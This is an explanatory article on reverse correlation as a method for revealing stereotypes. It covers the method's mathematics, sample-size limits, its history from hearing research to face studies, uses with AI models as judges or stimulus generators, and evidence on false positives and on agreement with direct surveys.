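# Reverse correlation as a test for stereotypes in image and text generators

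## How reverse correlation works

Reverse correlation is a method for finding out which features a judge looks for when deciding whether something fits a category. An experimenter shows the judge many randomly varied stimuli, records which ones it picks, and infers which features influenced those choices. Social psychologists have mostly used the method with faces. For example, a participant chooses the more trustworthy-looking of two noisy faces several hundred times, and a computer averages the noise from the chosen faces into a picture. Psychologists call this picture a classification image and treat it as a rough portrait of what the participant expects a trustworthy person to look like.

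The judge can be a model instead of a person. Since 2024 researchers have run related procedures on language models, vision-language models (which take images as well as text) and image generators. A chat model asked whether nurses are women will probably give a careful reply. If the same model has to choose repeatedly which of two random faces looks more like a nurse, it needs some criterion, and the question doesn't mention gender. Its choices might therefore show a stereotype that does not appear in its direct answers. Whether they can depends a good deal on what the procedure can recover from any judge, much of which can be worked out with arithmetic.

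### One experiment from start to finish

Shakil, Siddiqui and Rutherford (2025), in *Picture a scientist*, ran a fairly standard version with people. They started from a base image, the fixed picture that lies under every stimulus. Theirs was an average of 30 neutral faces, half male and half female, from four ethnic groups. Averaging blurs out individual features, so the resulting face doesn't resemble anyone in particular.

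Software then laid a random pattern of light and dark over the base face. It made a second copy with the pattern inverted, so the noise lightened one face wherever it darkened the other. The researchers made 300 such pairs. Twenty undergraduates viewed the two faces in each pair side by side and clicked on the one that looked more like a scientist. This is called a two-image forced choice because the students had to pick one face even if neither looked like a scientist. They did the same for "hero", "genius" and "person", with 300 trials for each.

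The last step is to average the noise in the images that the students picked. Noise unrelated to their choices tends to cancel out, while the patterns they favoured remain. The average is very faint, so the software increases its contrast before laying it back over the base face to produce the classification image. Shakil and colleagues showed their four images to 251 new people, who rated them on traits, gender and ethnicity. A design with a second group of raters is called a two-phase procedure. The raters judged the scientist image to be more White than the other three. There was no mention of ethnicity in the choice task, though the students had filled in a form asking for their own beforehand.

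*Visualising mental representations*, a primer on the method by Brinkman, Todorov and Dotsch (2017), traces the two-image task to a 2008 study. Dotsch and colleagues wanted to see how Dutch participants pictured Moroccan and Chinese faces, but their base image was a Scandinavian face. In the older task, participants rated one image at a time on a scale from "probably" one category to "probably" the other, and only the "probably" answers counted. Participants would hardly ever have rated a Scandinavian face with added noise as "probably Moroccan", so most trials would have been discarded. The two-image task uses every trial because participants must always choose one of the images.

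The base image also limits what can appear in the result. Brinkman and colleagues point out that a base face with a closed mouth makes it hard for an open mouth to emerge. An averaged White male face has been a frequent base even in work on non-White groups, according to *Intergroup evaluative bias in facial representations of immigrants and citizens*, which used one itself in a 400-trial task. Reverse correlation can work without a base image, but it takes many more trials. In a 2003 study that the primer describes, Gosselin and Schyns asked people to look for the letter S in pure noise on a 50-by-50-pixel grid, and an S appeared in the average after 20,000 trials. A base image reduces the number to several hundred, but the results stay blurry, which is one reason *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* replaced the noise with photorealistic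 stimuli.

### Why the average points at the template

Each noise pattern is really a list of numbers, n = (n₁, …, nₘ). In the toolbox that most face researchers use, m is 4,092, and each number sets the contrast of one small striped patch. Suppose that the judge has a template w, a list of weights of the same length. A weight is positive where more of that patch makes the face look more like a scientist, and negative where it makes the face look less like one. On each trial the judge adds up the products of weights and noise, w·n, and picks the original image if

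w·n + e > 0

and the inverse image otherwise. The term e is internal noise, which covers wavering, lapses of attention and anything else that would make the judge answer the same pair differently on another day.

Dotsch (2026), in *Reverse-Correlation Image-Classification Toolbox*, the manual for that software, codes each response r as +1 if the judge picked the original and −1 if it picked the inverse. Over N trials the classification image is then

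c = (1/N) · (r₁n₁ + r₂n₂ + … + r_N n_N)

where each n is now the whole pattern from one trial. Picking the inverse image adds −n, which is exactly the noise that the judge saw in it.

Tasks that show one image at a time instead need the average noise when the judge answered A minus the average when it answered B. *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues, 2014) gives this difference as c = (μ_AA + μ_BA) − (μ_AB + μ_BB) for stimuli that also have a true class, where the first letter is the true class and the second is the judge's answer. The two versions agree because picking one pattern in a forced choice between n and −n means rejecting its negative, so the difference between the average picked and rejected noise is twice the average picked noise.

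If the noise is Gaussian, with every number drawn independently from the same bell curve, then the expected value of c is proportional to w. Ahumada (2001), in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*, proves this for one-image tasks, and the same argument applies here. If we rotate the axes so that the first one runs along w, the judge's choice depends only on the first coordinate of the noise. Because the noise is Gaussian, the other coordinates are independent of the first, so they still average to zero after the trials are sorted by the judge's choice, leaving only a vector along w.

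If the template has length 1, the noise has variance 1, and the judge has no internal noise, that vector has length √(2/π), about 0.80. Gaussian internal noise of variance γ² divides the length by √(1 + γ²). An inconsistent judge therefore produces a fainter classification image, but on average it still points in the template's direction.

The proof depends on assumptions, none of which real judges fully meet. The most important is that the judge is roughly linear, meaning that it has one template and adds up the evidence. If a judge accepts two quite different kinds of face as a scientist, such as an old man with wild hair and a young woman with glasses, the classification image will be a blend that may match neither. Using inverse pairs also hides some preferences. A judge who responds to strong contrast around the eyes, whether dark or light, finds n and −n equally good, so that preference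 doesn't show up in the average.

The noise also has to be symmetric. Gaussian noise makes the classification image exactly proportional to the template. Other kinds of independent, symmetric noise make it approximately proportional, as long as no single weight dominates. For example, suppose each noise number is +1 or −1, set by a coin flip, and the template's weights are 3, 1 and 1. The two small weights together contribute at most 2, so the choices depend on the first number alone, and the classification image shows the other two weights as zero.

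Finally, the judge has to be stable. If its idea of a scientist changes halfway through, the result is an average of both ideas. If it always clicks on the left, the result is only leftover noise. Brinkman and colleagues note that averaging over participants also assumes that they all have much the same picture in mind.

### 300 trials and 4,092 numbers

Even if the classification image points in the right direction on average, the image from a single experiment can be far from the true template because the number of trials is limited. In the best case, with a perfectly linear judge, no internal noise and Gaussian stimuli, the expected correlation between the classification image and the true template is only about 0.21 after 300 trials with 4,092 noise parameters. With 10 parameters and the same number of trials, it is about 0.98.

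The signal is the same in both cases, a vector of length 0.80 along w. The error is what differs. In each direction other than w, the classification image holds an average of 300 random numbers. That average has a standard deviation of 1/√300, or about 0.06, which is small, but there are 4,091 such directions and their squares add up. The total error has a length of about √(4,091/300) ≈ 3.7, more than four times the signal, and

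0.80 / √(0.80² + 3.7²) ≈ 0.21.

With 10 parameters there are only nine other directions, the error has a length of about 0.17, and the signal is much larger than the error. In general the expected correlation is close to 1/√(1 + πm/2N), so it depends on the ratio of parameters (m) to trials (N).

| Noise parameters | 300 trials | 1,000 trials | 20,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
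| 60 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 4,092 (the common face toolbox) | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| 262,144 (every pixel of a 512 × 512 image) | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Brinkman and colleagues say a participant typically completes 300 to 1,000 trials. Dotsch's toolbox defaults to 770, which gives about 0.33. These figures are all for a flawless judge. If internal noise is as large as the noise in the stimuli, 0.21 falls to 0.15, but 0.98 falls only to 0.95.

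A better analysis would not help much, because the classification image is a weighted sum of the 300 patterns that the judge saw and can only point in directions that those patterns span. A template that points in a random direction has about √(300/4,092), or 27%, of its length in that space, so 0.27 is roughly the ceiling for any estimate built from those patterns alone. Adding participants does not raise this ceiling if they all judge the same pairs, as the students in the scientist experiment seem to have done. In *Individual differences in classification images of Mooney faces*, by contrast, the software drew new patterns for every participant, so each extra person added new directions.

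Published classification images probably look as good as they do because templates for faces point in special directions. The toolbox's noise has five layers, from coarse to fine, which divide the image into 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 squares. Each of these 341 squares mixes 12 striped gratings (six orientations, two phases), for a total of 4,092 gratings. Only 60 of them are in the two coarsest layers.

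In *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2021) had people sort noisy faces by gender and found 12 parameters that made a statistically significant difference to the choices. Nine of those were among the coarsest 60. If a template lay wholly within those 60 and the researcher analysed only them, 300 trials would recover it with a correlation of 0.87. A coarse parameter also covers far more of the picture than a fine one, so it has more effect on what a viewer sees. The figure of 0.21 applies to recovering every parameter. An experiment can recover broad shading well even if it gets the fine detail mostly wrong.

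The table suggests two solutions, and both suit experiments on AI models. One is to run more trials. A model does not get bored, so 20,000 trials are practical. The other is to replace the noise with a few sliders, each an adjustable direction in an image generator, such as more or less smiling. An experiment with ten sliders and 300 trials belongs in the top row. But the researcher then decides what can vary, and the experiment will miss any stereotype the sliders don't cover. Noise in thousands of dimensions doesn't require the researcher to make that choice, which was much of its appeal to psychologists.

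### From hearing tests to faces

The method began with a thesis in hearing research. Ahumada recounts that in 1965, as a graduate student, he taped a standard experiment in which listeners say whether they can hear a faint tone in noise. He hoped to find in the recordings what had made them say yes, but the tone was too weak to detect in the digitised tapes. He then narrowed the noise, played the same tape to listeners repeatedly to average out inconsistencies in their answers, and found correlations between the recorded sound and those answers.

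By 1971 he and Lovell were generating the sounds by computer and relating listeners' ratings to the energy at each frequency. The result was an auditory classification image, though it was not called that. False alarms are especially informative in such data, because when someone hears a tone that is not there, the noise must have resembled what they were listening for.

Those early results did not fit the model of a simple linear judge. The listeners weighted frequencies differently depending on whether a tone was present, and some of the weights were negative. Ahumada took this as a sign of several linear detectors whose outputs combine in a non-linear way. The formula's assumption of linearity was therefore doubtful from the start, but researchers have kept using the formula because a linear estimate is easy to compute and look at. Ahumada's first visual classification images followed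 in 1996, from 1,600 trials in which he himself judged whether two short lines were level.

Mangini and Biederman (2004), in *Making the ineffable explicit*, applied the method to faces. Their observers sorted noisy faces as male or female, as happy or unhappy, and as Tom Cruise or John Travolta. The observers did not know that the face under the noise was always the same within a task and lay midway between the two options. Only the noise could make one image look like Cruise and the next like Travolta. The researchers averaged the noise patterns for each response, took the difference between the two averages, and laid it over the face. They considered the resulting images excellent prototypes of each class.

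Moving from identifying faces to making social judgements is a bigger step than it looks, because there is a fact about whether a face belongs to Tom Cruise but no comparable fact about whether a blurred average is trustworthy. In *Reverse Correlating Social Face Perception*, Dotsch and Todorov (2012) asked participants to pick the more trustworthy of two noisy faces or, in other conditions, the more untrustworthy, dominant or submissive one. Independent raters saw the intended traits in the resulting images, and the informative regions were mostly the mouth, eyes, eyebrows and hair.

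### What an AI model can do in such an experiment

A model can replace the participant as the judge. Song and colleagues did this with VGG-Face, a neural network for recognising faces, which they retrained to tell men from women. They gave it 20,000 noisy versions of a gender-neutral face, averaged the noise in the faces it gave each label, and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting classification image correlated at 0.73 with one from 16 people who had done the same task. Everything in the previous sections, including the assumptions, also applies when the judge is a model.

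A model can also generate the stimuli, while people or another model judge them. Vondrick and colleagues drew 150,000 random points in the feature space of a computer-vision system, the set of internal measurements it uses to describe an image. An algorithm turned each point back into a picture, and online workers said whether they could see, for example, a car. The average of the pictures in which they reported a car looked like a vehicle on a dark road under a lighter sky, although nobody had put a car into any of them.

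Some of that structure may come from the generator, because random points in a feature space produce more ordered pictures than random pixels do. One comparison avoids this problem. Workers in India and the United States looked for sports balls in noise from the same generator, and the Indian average came out red while the American one came out orange or brown. The paper suggests that the Indian workers may have pictured cricket balls, and the American workers basketballs and American footballs. Whatever the explanation, the generator cannot account for the difference, because it was the same for both groups.

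The model may instead be the object of study, as when a researcher wants to know which face an image generator represents as most typical of a nurse. This is not strictly reverse correlation, because there is no judge and there are no choices to average. The formula above therefore does not apply, and the researcher has to extract the prototype from the generator some other way.

When a study combines these roles, identifying where a stereotype comes from takes care. If a generator supplies faces and a language model picks the ones that look like doctors, a run of pale male doctors could reflect either bias in the language model's choices or a generator that rarely produced other faces. Brinkman and colleagues make the same point about human participants, whose classification images reflect not only their mental images but also the stimulus set and how well they did the task.

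### What "implicit" can mean

Papers in this area often say that they reveal implicit representations or implicit bias, and the word covers at least three different things.

It can mean an association that the task never mentions and the judge never states. In the primer's example, a Dutch participant is asked only to pick the more Moroccan-looking face, and keeps picking the one that looks a bit more criminal. Brinkman and colleagues contrast this with the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they use the same two keys to sort both faces from two groups and good or bad words. Showing participants those words may prompt a bias that would not otherwise have come up. In reverse correlation, the participant hears only the name of the category.

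The authors add that participants might not be aware of their own criteria. That is possible, but the procedure doesn't test it. A participant could know that they are choosing the nastier face each time.

"Implicit" can also mean an internal state, such as a stored picture in someone's head or a pattern of activity inside a neural network. Mangini and Biederman had this in mind when they claimed to estimate what is "in the subject's (rather than the experimenter's) head". Brinkman and colleagues go further, proposing that classification images reflect internal representations that help determine how people see others, though they say the idea still needs testing. But very different mechanisms can produce the same choices. The template w is the set of weights that would reproduce the judge's picks if the judge were linear, and a judge can have such a w without storing anything that resembles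 it.

The third meaning is a pattern in choices. This is the only one the method measures directly, because the formula uses only the noise patterns and the responses. Showing that an association is unstated requires asking the judge about it directly and comparing the answer with the judge's choices. Showing that it corresponds to an internal state requires evidence from inside the system, which is hard to get from a person and easier to get from a model whose weights can be inspected.

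## What experiments with people found, and whether asking them would have shown the same

Social psychologists have used noisy faces to study how people picture Moroccans, managers, feminists, welfare recipients, atheists and many other groups. A common rationale is that a stereotype will influence which faces people choose even if they don't admit to it or don't know they hold it. Few of the researchers also asked their participants about the stereotype, so it was hard to tell whether the images showed anything more than direct questions would have, until a team at McGill University asked those questions.

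### Stereotypes that the researchers expected

*Ethnic Out-Group Faces Are Biased in the Prejudiced Mind* (2008) introduced the two-image task. In it, Dotsch and colleagues tested their prediction that Dutch people with more prejudice against Moroccans would picture Moroccan faces more negatively. They measured prejudice with an Implicit Association Test and had other people rate the participants' images of Moroccans. The raters judged the faces from more prejudiced participants to be more criminal and less trustworthy. The first study compared images averaged over subgroups. The second used more trials, which made each person's image clearer, and found the same relationship across individual participants.

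The researchers were testing whether the faces would look criminal, but the task never mentioned crime. Dotsch, Wigboldus and van Knippenberg (2011), in *Biased Allocation of Faces to Social Categories*, later tested the association in the opposite direction by having participants sort faces into ethnic categories. Participants put too many of the criminal-looking faces in the Moroccan category.

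Two other results make it harder to read a negative image as evidence of a specific stereotype. Ratner, Dotsch and colleagues told people at random that they tended to overestimate or underestimate the number of dots on a screen, then had them pick faces that looked like over-estimators or under-estimators. The images of people's own group looked more favourable than those of the other group, though there is presumably no stereotype of how dot over-estimators look. In a student thesis, *That's the guy!*, Bentlage (2015) expected prejudiced participants to make criminals from another group look worse, but they made criminals from their own group look worse too. The thesis is weak evidence because only 21 people produced images for it, but prejudice scores may partly reflect a general tendency to pick nastier faces.

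In *The Relationship Between Mental Representations of Welfare Recipients and Attitudes Toward Welfare*, Brown-Iannuzzi and colleagues (2017) also started with a clear expectation. Scholars had argued that Americans oppose welfare partly because of stereotypes about African Americans, which assumes that Americans picture Black recipients when they think of welfare. The researchers tested this assumption with 400 pairs of faces. Their base image blended a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman, so variations of it could look more Black or more White.

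According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Image of ‘Typical’ Welfare Recipient Linked With Racial Stereotypes*, new raters saw the welfare-recipient face as more African American than a comparison face, and as lazier, less competent, more hostile and less human. The instructions had mentioned none of these traits. In another experiment, 229 people who believed the two faces were composites of real applicants were less willing to give food stamps or cash to the person in the welfare-recipient image. That experiment shows that the picture affects people who look at it, but not that the people who produced it vote or judge applicants accordingly.

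The researchers built the non-recipient face from the faces that participants had passed over. No participant had picked faces for looking like non-recipients. With inverse pairs, anything that makes the recipient look darker or sadder, including leftover noise, makes the other face look lighter or happier by the same amount. The two faces therefore differ from each other twice as much as either differs from the base image.

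Brown-Iannuzzi and Payne also say that Americans "overwhelmingly imagine a Black person". An average cannot establish this, because it would look much the same whether everyone's choices leaned slightly that way or only a minority's leaned strongly.

### Images from people who reject the stereotype

If people openly express a stereotype, a questionnaire will find it. Reverse correlation is more useful when people's mental images differ from their stated views. In *Blatant Dehumanization in the Mind's Eye*, Petsko, Lei and colleagues looked for such cases in the United States. They recruited 108 online workers and then a more representative panel of 336 people, none of whom identified as Arab. Each person judged 300 pairs of faces, answering the same question for every pair, either "Who looks more Arab?" or "Who looks more American?"

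The participants then stated their views by rating how well traits such as "savage, aggressive" described each group and placing each group on a 100-point slider under the familiar drawing of human evolution. Over seven studies, 2,301 new raters scored the images on the same two scales.

The Arab face averaged over all participants looked much less human to raters than the American one, by 1.24 standard deviations. Part of this gap reflected general unpleasantness, since raters gave the Arab faces 29 out of 100 for warmth and the American faces 68. After the researchers adjusted for warmth and for the raters' stated bias against Arabs, the gap fell to 0.46. Images from single participants, which are noisier, showed gaps of 0.38 and 0.32 in the two samples before adjustment and 0.16 and 0.11 after it.

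A survey would have found the average difference too. On the evolution slider, the same participants placed Arabs 21 points below Americans in the first sample and 13 points below in the second. But a survey would have missed how widely the difference extended across participants. In the panel, the researchers made separate images from the quarter of participants who expressed the least dehumanising views and the quarter who expressed the most. The adjusted gap was 0.43 for the least dehumanising quarter and 0.57 for the most, a difference that was barely statistically significant. In the smaller sample, which they split at the median, the gaps were 0.45 for the lower half and 0.49 for the upper half. Liberals' and conservatives' images were also similar, although left-wing participants had expressed little or no dehumanisation when asked.

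Petsko and colleagues conclude that ideology had "virtually zero impact" in the panel, because a formal test put its effect below 0.04 for each standard deviation of ideology. But the average gap on this scale was only 0.11. An effect just under 0.04 would pass the test, yet the gap would be almost 0.15 for someone one standard deviation to the right of the mean and just over 0.07 for someone equally far to the left. Conservatives' images would then be about twice as dehumanising as liberals'. The actual estimates were close to zero, so the two groups may well be alike, but the test allows a larger difference than the conclusion suggests.

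The raters are a bigger problem, because those with more stated bias against Arabs saw the Arab images as less human. Some of the dehumanisation therefore came from the raters. The researchers adjusted for this using the raters' answers about their own views, but their main conclusion is that such answers understate dehumanisation. If that is true of the people who made the images, it is probably true of the raters too, and the adjustment then removes only part of the raters' effect.

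Merrell, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Possession in the Mind’s Eye*, found a similar pattern in British views of the poor. Their 625 image producers each completed 300 trials with a White male base face, according to PsyPost's *Egalitarians and anti-egalitarians share the same negative mental image of the poor*. Participants who favoured equality between groups expressed kinder views of poor people than those who opposed it, but the two groups produced similarly negative images. This held both in a comparison of pixel brightness and in ratings by two further samples, of 394 and 348 people. However, egalitarian raters saw less difference between the poor and rich faces than anti-egalitarian raters did.

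Neither study shows that egalitarians secretly agree with the stereotype. Someone asked to pick the more Arab-looking face may rely on an image from films and news reports, whether or not they believe it is accurate. Petsko and colleagues raise this possibility. The median participant in their panel had no Arab friends, and exploratory analyses suggested that people with more positive contact with Arabs produced less dehumanising images.

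### Results that nobody predicted

Kunst, Juettemeier and colleagues (2023), in *Investigation of gender bias in the mental imagery of faces*, preregistered a prediction that people picture a generic "person" as a man. An earlier study they cite supported this prediction. In it, men asked to come up with a typical person almost always named a man, and so did about half of the women. Kunst and colleagues recruited 645 students in China, Ghana, Norway, Pakistan, Turkey and the United States. Each student saw 300 pairs of faces and picked the one in each pair that looked more like a typical person. The base face was an equal blend of male and female faces.

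In all six countries, the images were more female than male. A face-analysis program labelled about 94% of them as women, judging by the reported test statistic. In a better comparison, which adjusts for how the program scored the noisy stimuli, the images still resembled the average woman more than the average man, with a standardised difference of 0.62. Human raters also saw a shift towards female, but a small one. On an 11-point scale from man to woman, they rated images made by women 0.73 points closer to the female end than the stimuli, and images made by men 0.47 points closer. Participants' sexism and the number of men they knew made no reliable difference.

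So the method can produce a result that its users did not expect, but it is less certain that this result reflects people's idea of a person. *Visualising mental representations* recommends discarding any image with an informational value below 1.96. This score measures how far an image differs from one made by random clicking, and the average here was 0.65. Kunst and colleagues suggest that people may have no clear picture of a generic person. But in their follow-up, 115 Americans also made images of a man and a woman, with 150 trials for each category, and those images scored no better (0.52 and 0.58). People surely have some idea of what a man looks like, so too few trials or careless clicking seems a more likely explanation.

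The agreement between countries is also weaker evidence than it looks, because every student judged the same 300 pairs. If the more feminine face in many of those pairs also looked friendlier, students everywhere might have picked it for that reason. The researchers found that contrast in the images could not explain the result, but they did not measure emotional expression.

The follow-up gives some independent support by comparing the noise patterns directly. A participant's "person" pattern correlated at 0.07 with their "woman" pattern and at 0.01 with their "man" pattern. Nearly all of the difference came from female participants, whose correlations were 0.12 and −0.01, compared with 0.03 and 0.02 for male participants.

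Shakil and colleagues also found that the "person" image looked feminine, though only four of their 20 image producers were men. Their predictions about the scientist were partly right. The scientist image looked more White than the others, but the effect was fairly modest, with a Cohen's f of 0.20 (by convention, 0.1 is small, 0.25 medium and 0.4 large). The effect for maleness was larger, at 0.48, but according to the reported follow-up tests, it arose because the "person" image looked less male than the other three. The tests do not show that the scientist looked more male than the hero or the genius, although Shakil and colleagues say so in their discussion.

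Raters found the scientist less competent and less smart than either the genius or the ordinary person. Shakil and colleagues had expected the scientist to match the genius on intelligence and the hero on competence, and they suggest that distrust of scientists during the COVID-19 pandemic may explain the result. But the scientist image tended to come last on all 19 personality traits, from funny to well-spoken, which would also happen if that one face looked a bit grim and raters marked it down for everything. The study used only one image per category, and two-phase designs that rate a single group image are prone to false positives. The researchers also didn't ask the students whether they thought scientists were incompetent.

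### Turning the findings into questions

In *The Mind's "Aye"?*, Axt, Siemers and colleagues asked people directly. They searched three databases for papers published before 22 September 2020 with the keyword "reverse correlation" and found 913 records, most of them unrelated to social psychology. They kept two-phase studies that concerned real social groups and could be turned into a survey, which left 23 papers containing 32 studies and 148 separate analyses. Only 13% of the original studies had included a parallel self-report question.

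The new participants then answered a question based on each analysis. Raters in one study had judged the face of a "nursery teacher" to be warmer than that of a "manager", so the new participants said how warm nursery teachers and managers are. In another study, the face of a terrorist "driven by mental illness" had looked better off than the faces of other terrorists, so they said whether such a person was likely to have a high or low socioeconomic status. When a question about one group might influence answers about another, different participants answered each question.

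A total of 3,441 people took part online. The samples gave a median chance above 99% of detecting an effect of the original size, so small samples cannot explain many of the failures.

A finding counted as reproduced if the survey and the images led to the same conclusion at p < .05, so a null result could also be reproduced. This was true of 82 of the 148 conclusions, or 55%. The figure rises to 59% if every study has equal weight, regardless of how many analyses it contained.

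Stereotypes that showed a strong effect in the images were no more likely than others to show a strong effect in people's answers (the correlation between effect sizes was −0.06). Axt and colleagues warn against making too much of this, because 91% of the original studies used group images, which can exaggerate effects, and many of the original samples differed from the online ones. Leaving out two unusual papers raises the correlation to about 0.2.

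The 55% agreement is about what two unrelated methods would show by chance if each produced significant results as often as these did. The survey questions confirmed 73 of the 127 differences that the images had shown (57%), and they found a difference in 12 of the 21 cases where the images had shown none (also 57%). Knowing that an image study had found a difference was therefore almost no help in predicting whether a survey would find one.

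The two methods may agree mainly on the direction of a difference. The paper defines a match by whether both tests rejected the null hypothesis, but its discussion suggests that reversed results counted as failures. If so, the 73 confirmed differences all pointed the same way in both methods, which would be very unlikely if the methods were unrelated. The images and the surveys would then mostly agree about which group people see as warmer or more threatening, but disagree about how large the difference is and whether it is detectable.

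To find out what predicted a match, the researchers had three more samples of 50 to 60 people rate the 148 findings, except for a few late additions. One finding, for example, was that a Black athlete's face looked more typical of Black people than a Black businessman's. One sample rated how offended others would be if someone admitted to this belief, another how hard it was to imagine the two people, and the third how surprising the finding would be.

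Unsurprising findings, which the paper calls intuitive, were far more likely to reproduce (r = .55). Findings that would be offensive to admit were somewhat less likely to reproduce (r = −.21), but they also tended to be surprising. When the researchers analysed all three ratings together, only surprise still predicted whether a finding reproduced.

### Hidden stereotypes or mistaken findings

The 66 failures could mean that the images captured beliefs that people will not or cannot report, or that many of the original findings were wrong. Neither explanation applies to all 66. In 12 cases, survey respondents readily expressed a difference that the images had not shown.

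Another ten or so of these findings come from a single paper on atheists. In the original study, raters found a religious believer's face more trustworthy and less hostile than an atheist's. When Axt and colleagues asked 231 people about the two groups, 10 of the 12 results went the other way, with believers rated as more hostile and less trustworthy. A second survey, of 193 people, reversed six of the 12. If reversals count as failures, that leaves at most 44 findings, or 30% of the total, where the images showed a difference and the answers didn't.

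If people were concealing what they think, the failures should be concentrated among stereotypes that are offensive but unsurprising, which everyone knows and nobody wants to admit to holding. With surprise held constant, more offensive findings were indeed less likely to reproduce, but the estimate was imprecise (−0.33, with a standard error of 0.30), and the true effect could easily be zero. Concealment may explain some failures, but there is little sign that it explains most of them.

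The link with surprise is harder to interpret. If people are unaware of a stereotype, they should be surprised to hear about it and unable to report it. But surprising findings are also more likely to be false. For example, suppose a study detects 80% of real differences and wrongly reports a difference in 5% of cases where there is none. If half of the differences that researchers look for are real, 94% of their positive results will be correct. If only one in ten is real, 64% will be. A higher rate of false positives lowers both percentages, but it lowers the second, which represents surprising findings, by more.

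A person who isn't surprised to hear that people see managers as cold has more or less reported the stereotype already, so the correlation between surprise and reproduction may partly mean that two ways of asking about a stereotype give similar answers.

Other features of the original studies support the second explanation. About 86% of their results were significant, which suggests that null results often went unpublished. Their median effect was also larger than the surveys' (r = .39 against .24), as expected if group images inflate differences. But an inflated effect can still be real, and people who conceal a stereotype would also give weaker answers in surveys. Errors probably account for a good share of the 44, but the comparison cannot show how many.

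The atheist study suggests a third possibility, that the two methods measured different things. A face can only show how someone looks, while the survey was about what believers are like. Axt and colleagues followed this up with 54 people, 76% of whom agreed that religious people may look kind or trustworthy but often have personalities that don't match. In this case, people could report what the images showed when asked about appearance.

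### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The three explanations lead to different predictions, and most of the tests are cheap.

| Test | People hide the belief or are unaware of it | The image finding was a mistake | Looks and character differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the image task with new people, new noise and individual images | Same result | Result disappears | Same result |
| Ask how a typical member of the group looks | Answers still don't match the images | Answers still don't match the images | Answers match the images |
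| Give people a strong reason to be candid | Answers move towards the images, if people were hiding the belief | No change | No change |

The new noise matters because a second group judging the same pairs can reproduce a result that arose from chance features of those pairs. Individual images show how much people differ, which a single group image cannot show. The second Dutch study and the Arab study each meet part of this standard. The Arab study found its main effect in two samples and in individual images. Both studies' results are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though the raters' biases could still have affected them.

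Petsko and colleagues came closest to testing whether people know what their images look like. They showed the panel five images from the first sample, ranging from the least to the most dehumanising, and asked which one their own would resemble. The most accurate guesser would win a $25 gift card. The guesses were almost unrelated to how dehumanising the real images were, with a standardised slope of 0.02. Participants also guessed where they ranked among American adults for how negative their image was, and these guesses were unrelated to their actual rank.

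This could mean that people lack insight into their own stereotypes, or it could be because an individual image from 300 trials contains a lot of leftover noise, which nobody can predict. A fairer test would have each person complete the task twice, with different noise patterns, and check that the two images agree before asking anyone to predict them.

The most informative design would have the same people make their own images, rate them and answer the matching questions, so that researchers could compare each person's image with their answers. Axt and colleagues recommend this design. They also suggest letting raters describe the images in their own words, because raters usually score only the traits that researchers have listed and cannot report anything else they see in a face. In the studies that the McGill team collected, only six of the 148 outcomes, from three papers, were based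 on individual images. That is too few to show whether the people with the most negative images also give the most negative answers.

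## How often the method finds patterns that are not there

Reverse correlation produces a picture from any set of responses, including random ones. If someone clicks through 300 pairs of faces without looking, the software still averages the 300 noise patterns they clicked on. This average is faint, but so is the average from an attentive participant, and the software usually increases the contrast of both to match the base face. The random clicks therefore produce a slightly distorted face, which may well seem to have a frown or a heavier jaw. Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the informational value of classification images*, warn that researchers can easily trick themselves into reading meaning into such a picture.

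Adding participants doesn't help if they all click at random. The average over 100 of them is ten times fainter than one person's image, but rescaling restores the contrast. *Visualising mental representations* describes a safer option, which multiplies every image in a study by the same factor so that weak images stay weak. This works if at least one image contains a strong signal, but otherwise the software amplifies noise in all of them.

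People also see things in noise. *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2003) reports two experiments in which observers looked at white noise and firmly believed that they saw a letter S or, in the second experiment, a smile on a face. In the letter experiment, the average did show an S, so the observers' choices reflected what they were looking for, but that experiment had eight trials for every pixel. A typical face study has 300 trials for 4,092 noise parameters, or about one trial for every 14 parameters. With so little data, someone who looks at the finished image can be just as convinced that they see a criminal's face even when the average doesn't contain one.

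### Two random faces and a hundred raters

Most studies in social psychology ask new people to rate the images. In the usual two-phase procedure, this makes false positives more likely, even though it sounds like a safeguard.

Suppose 50 people pick faces that look like a banker and another 50 pick faces that look like a farmer, but none of them has any idea how either should look. Each group's choices produce one average image. The two images will differ by chance, and one of them, say the banker, will look a bit colder. A hundred raters then see both faces. Most notice that the banker looks colder, and the difference in their ratings is statistically significant.

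The significance test shows that another hundred raters would probably agree about these two pictures. But the researcher wanted to know whether another 50 people would also produce a cold-looking banker, and the study has only one image per condition to answer that. *The Neglected C of Intercultural Relations*, a paper on how people living abroad picture the locals, explains that the group images and the ratings both vary by chance, but the test only accounts for variation in the ratings.

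The size of the problem depends on how different two random images look. Suppose each rater scores both faces, and measure everything in standard deviations of the raters' difference scores. Let τ be the typical size of the chance difference between two random images (its standard deviation over many such pairs). With n raters, the test statistic has a variance of 1 + nτ² instead of 1, so the false-positive rate is the probability that a standard normal variable lies further from zero than

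1.96 / √(1 + nτ²).

| Typical chance difference (τ) | 25 raters | 100 raters | 400 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 17% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 38% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 70% | 85% |

A difference of 0.2 is small by the usual conventions, but with 400 raters it would produce a false finding in most studies of groups that nobody pictures differently. Recruiting more raters, which normally makes a study more trustworthy, makes false findings more common here.

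Cone and colleagues (2020) drew attention to the method's false positives in *Type I Error Is Inflated in the Two-Phase Reverse Correlation Procedure*. The team's project description, on the Center for Computational Sciences page *Brown-Iannuzzi, Jazmin*, lists four planned simulations. The first was to estimate the false-positive rate under normal experimental conditions. The others would treat every simulated participant independently, average over participants, or group some participants and leave the rest separate. According to Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt (2024), in *Introducing the brief reverse correlation*, Cone and colleagues showed that average images can considerably increase the false-positive rate. They also estimated that about 66% of past research might have a raised risk of false positives, which doesn't mean that 66% of the findings are false.

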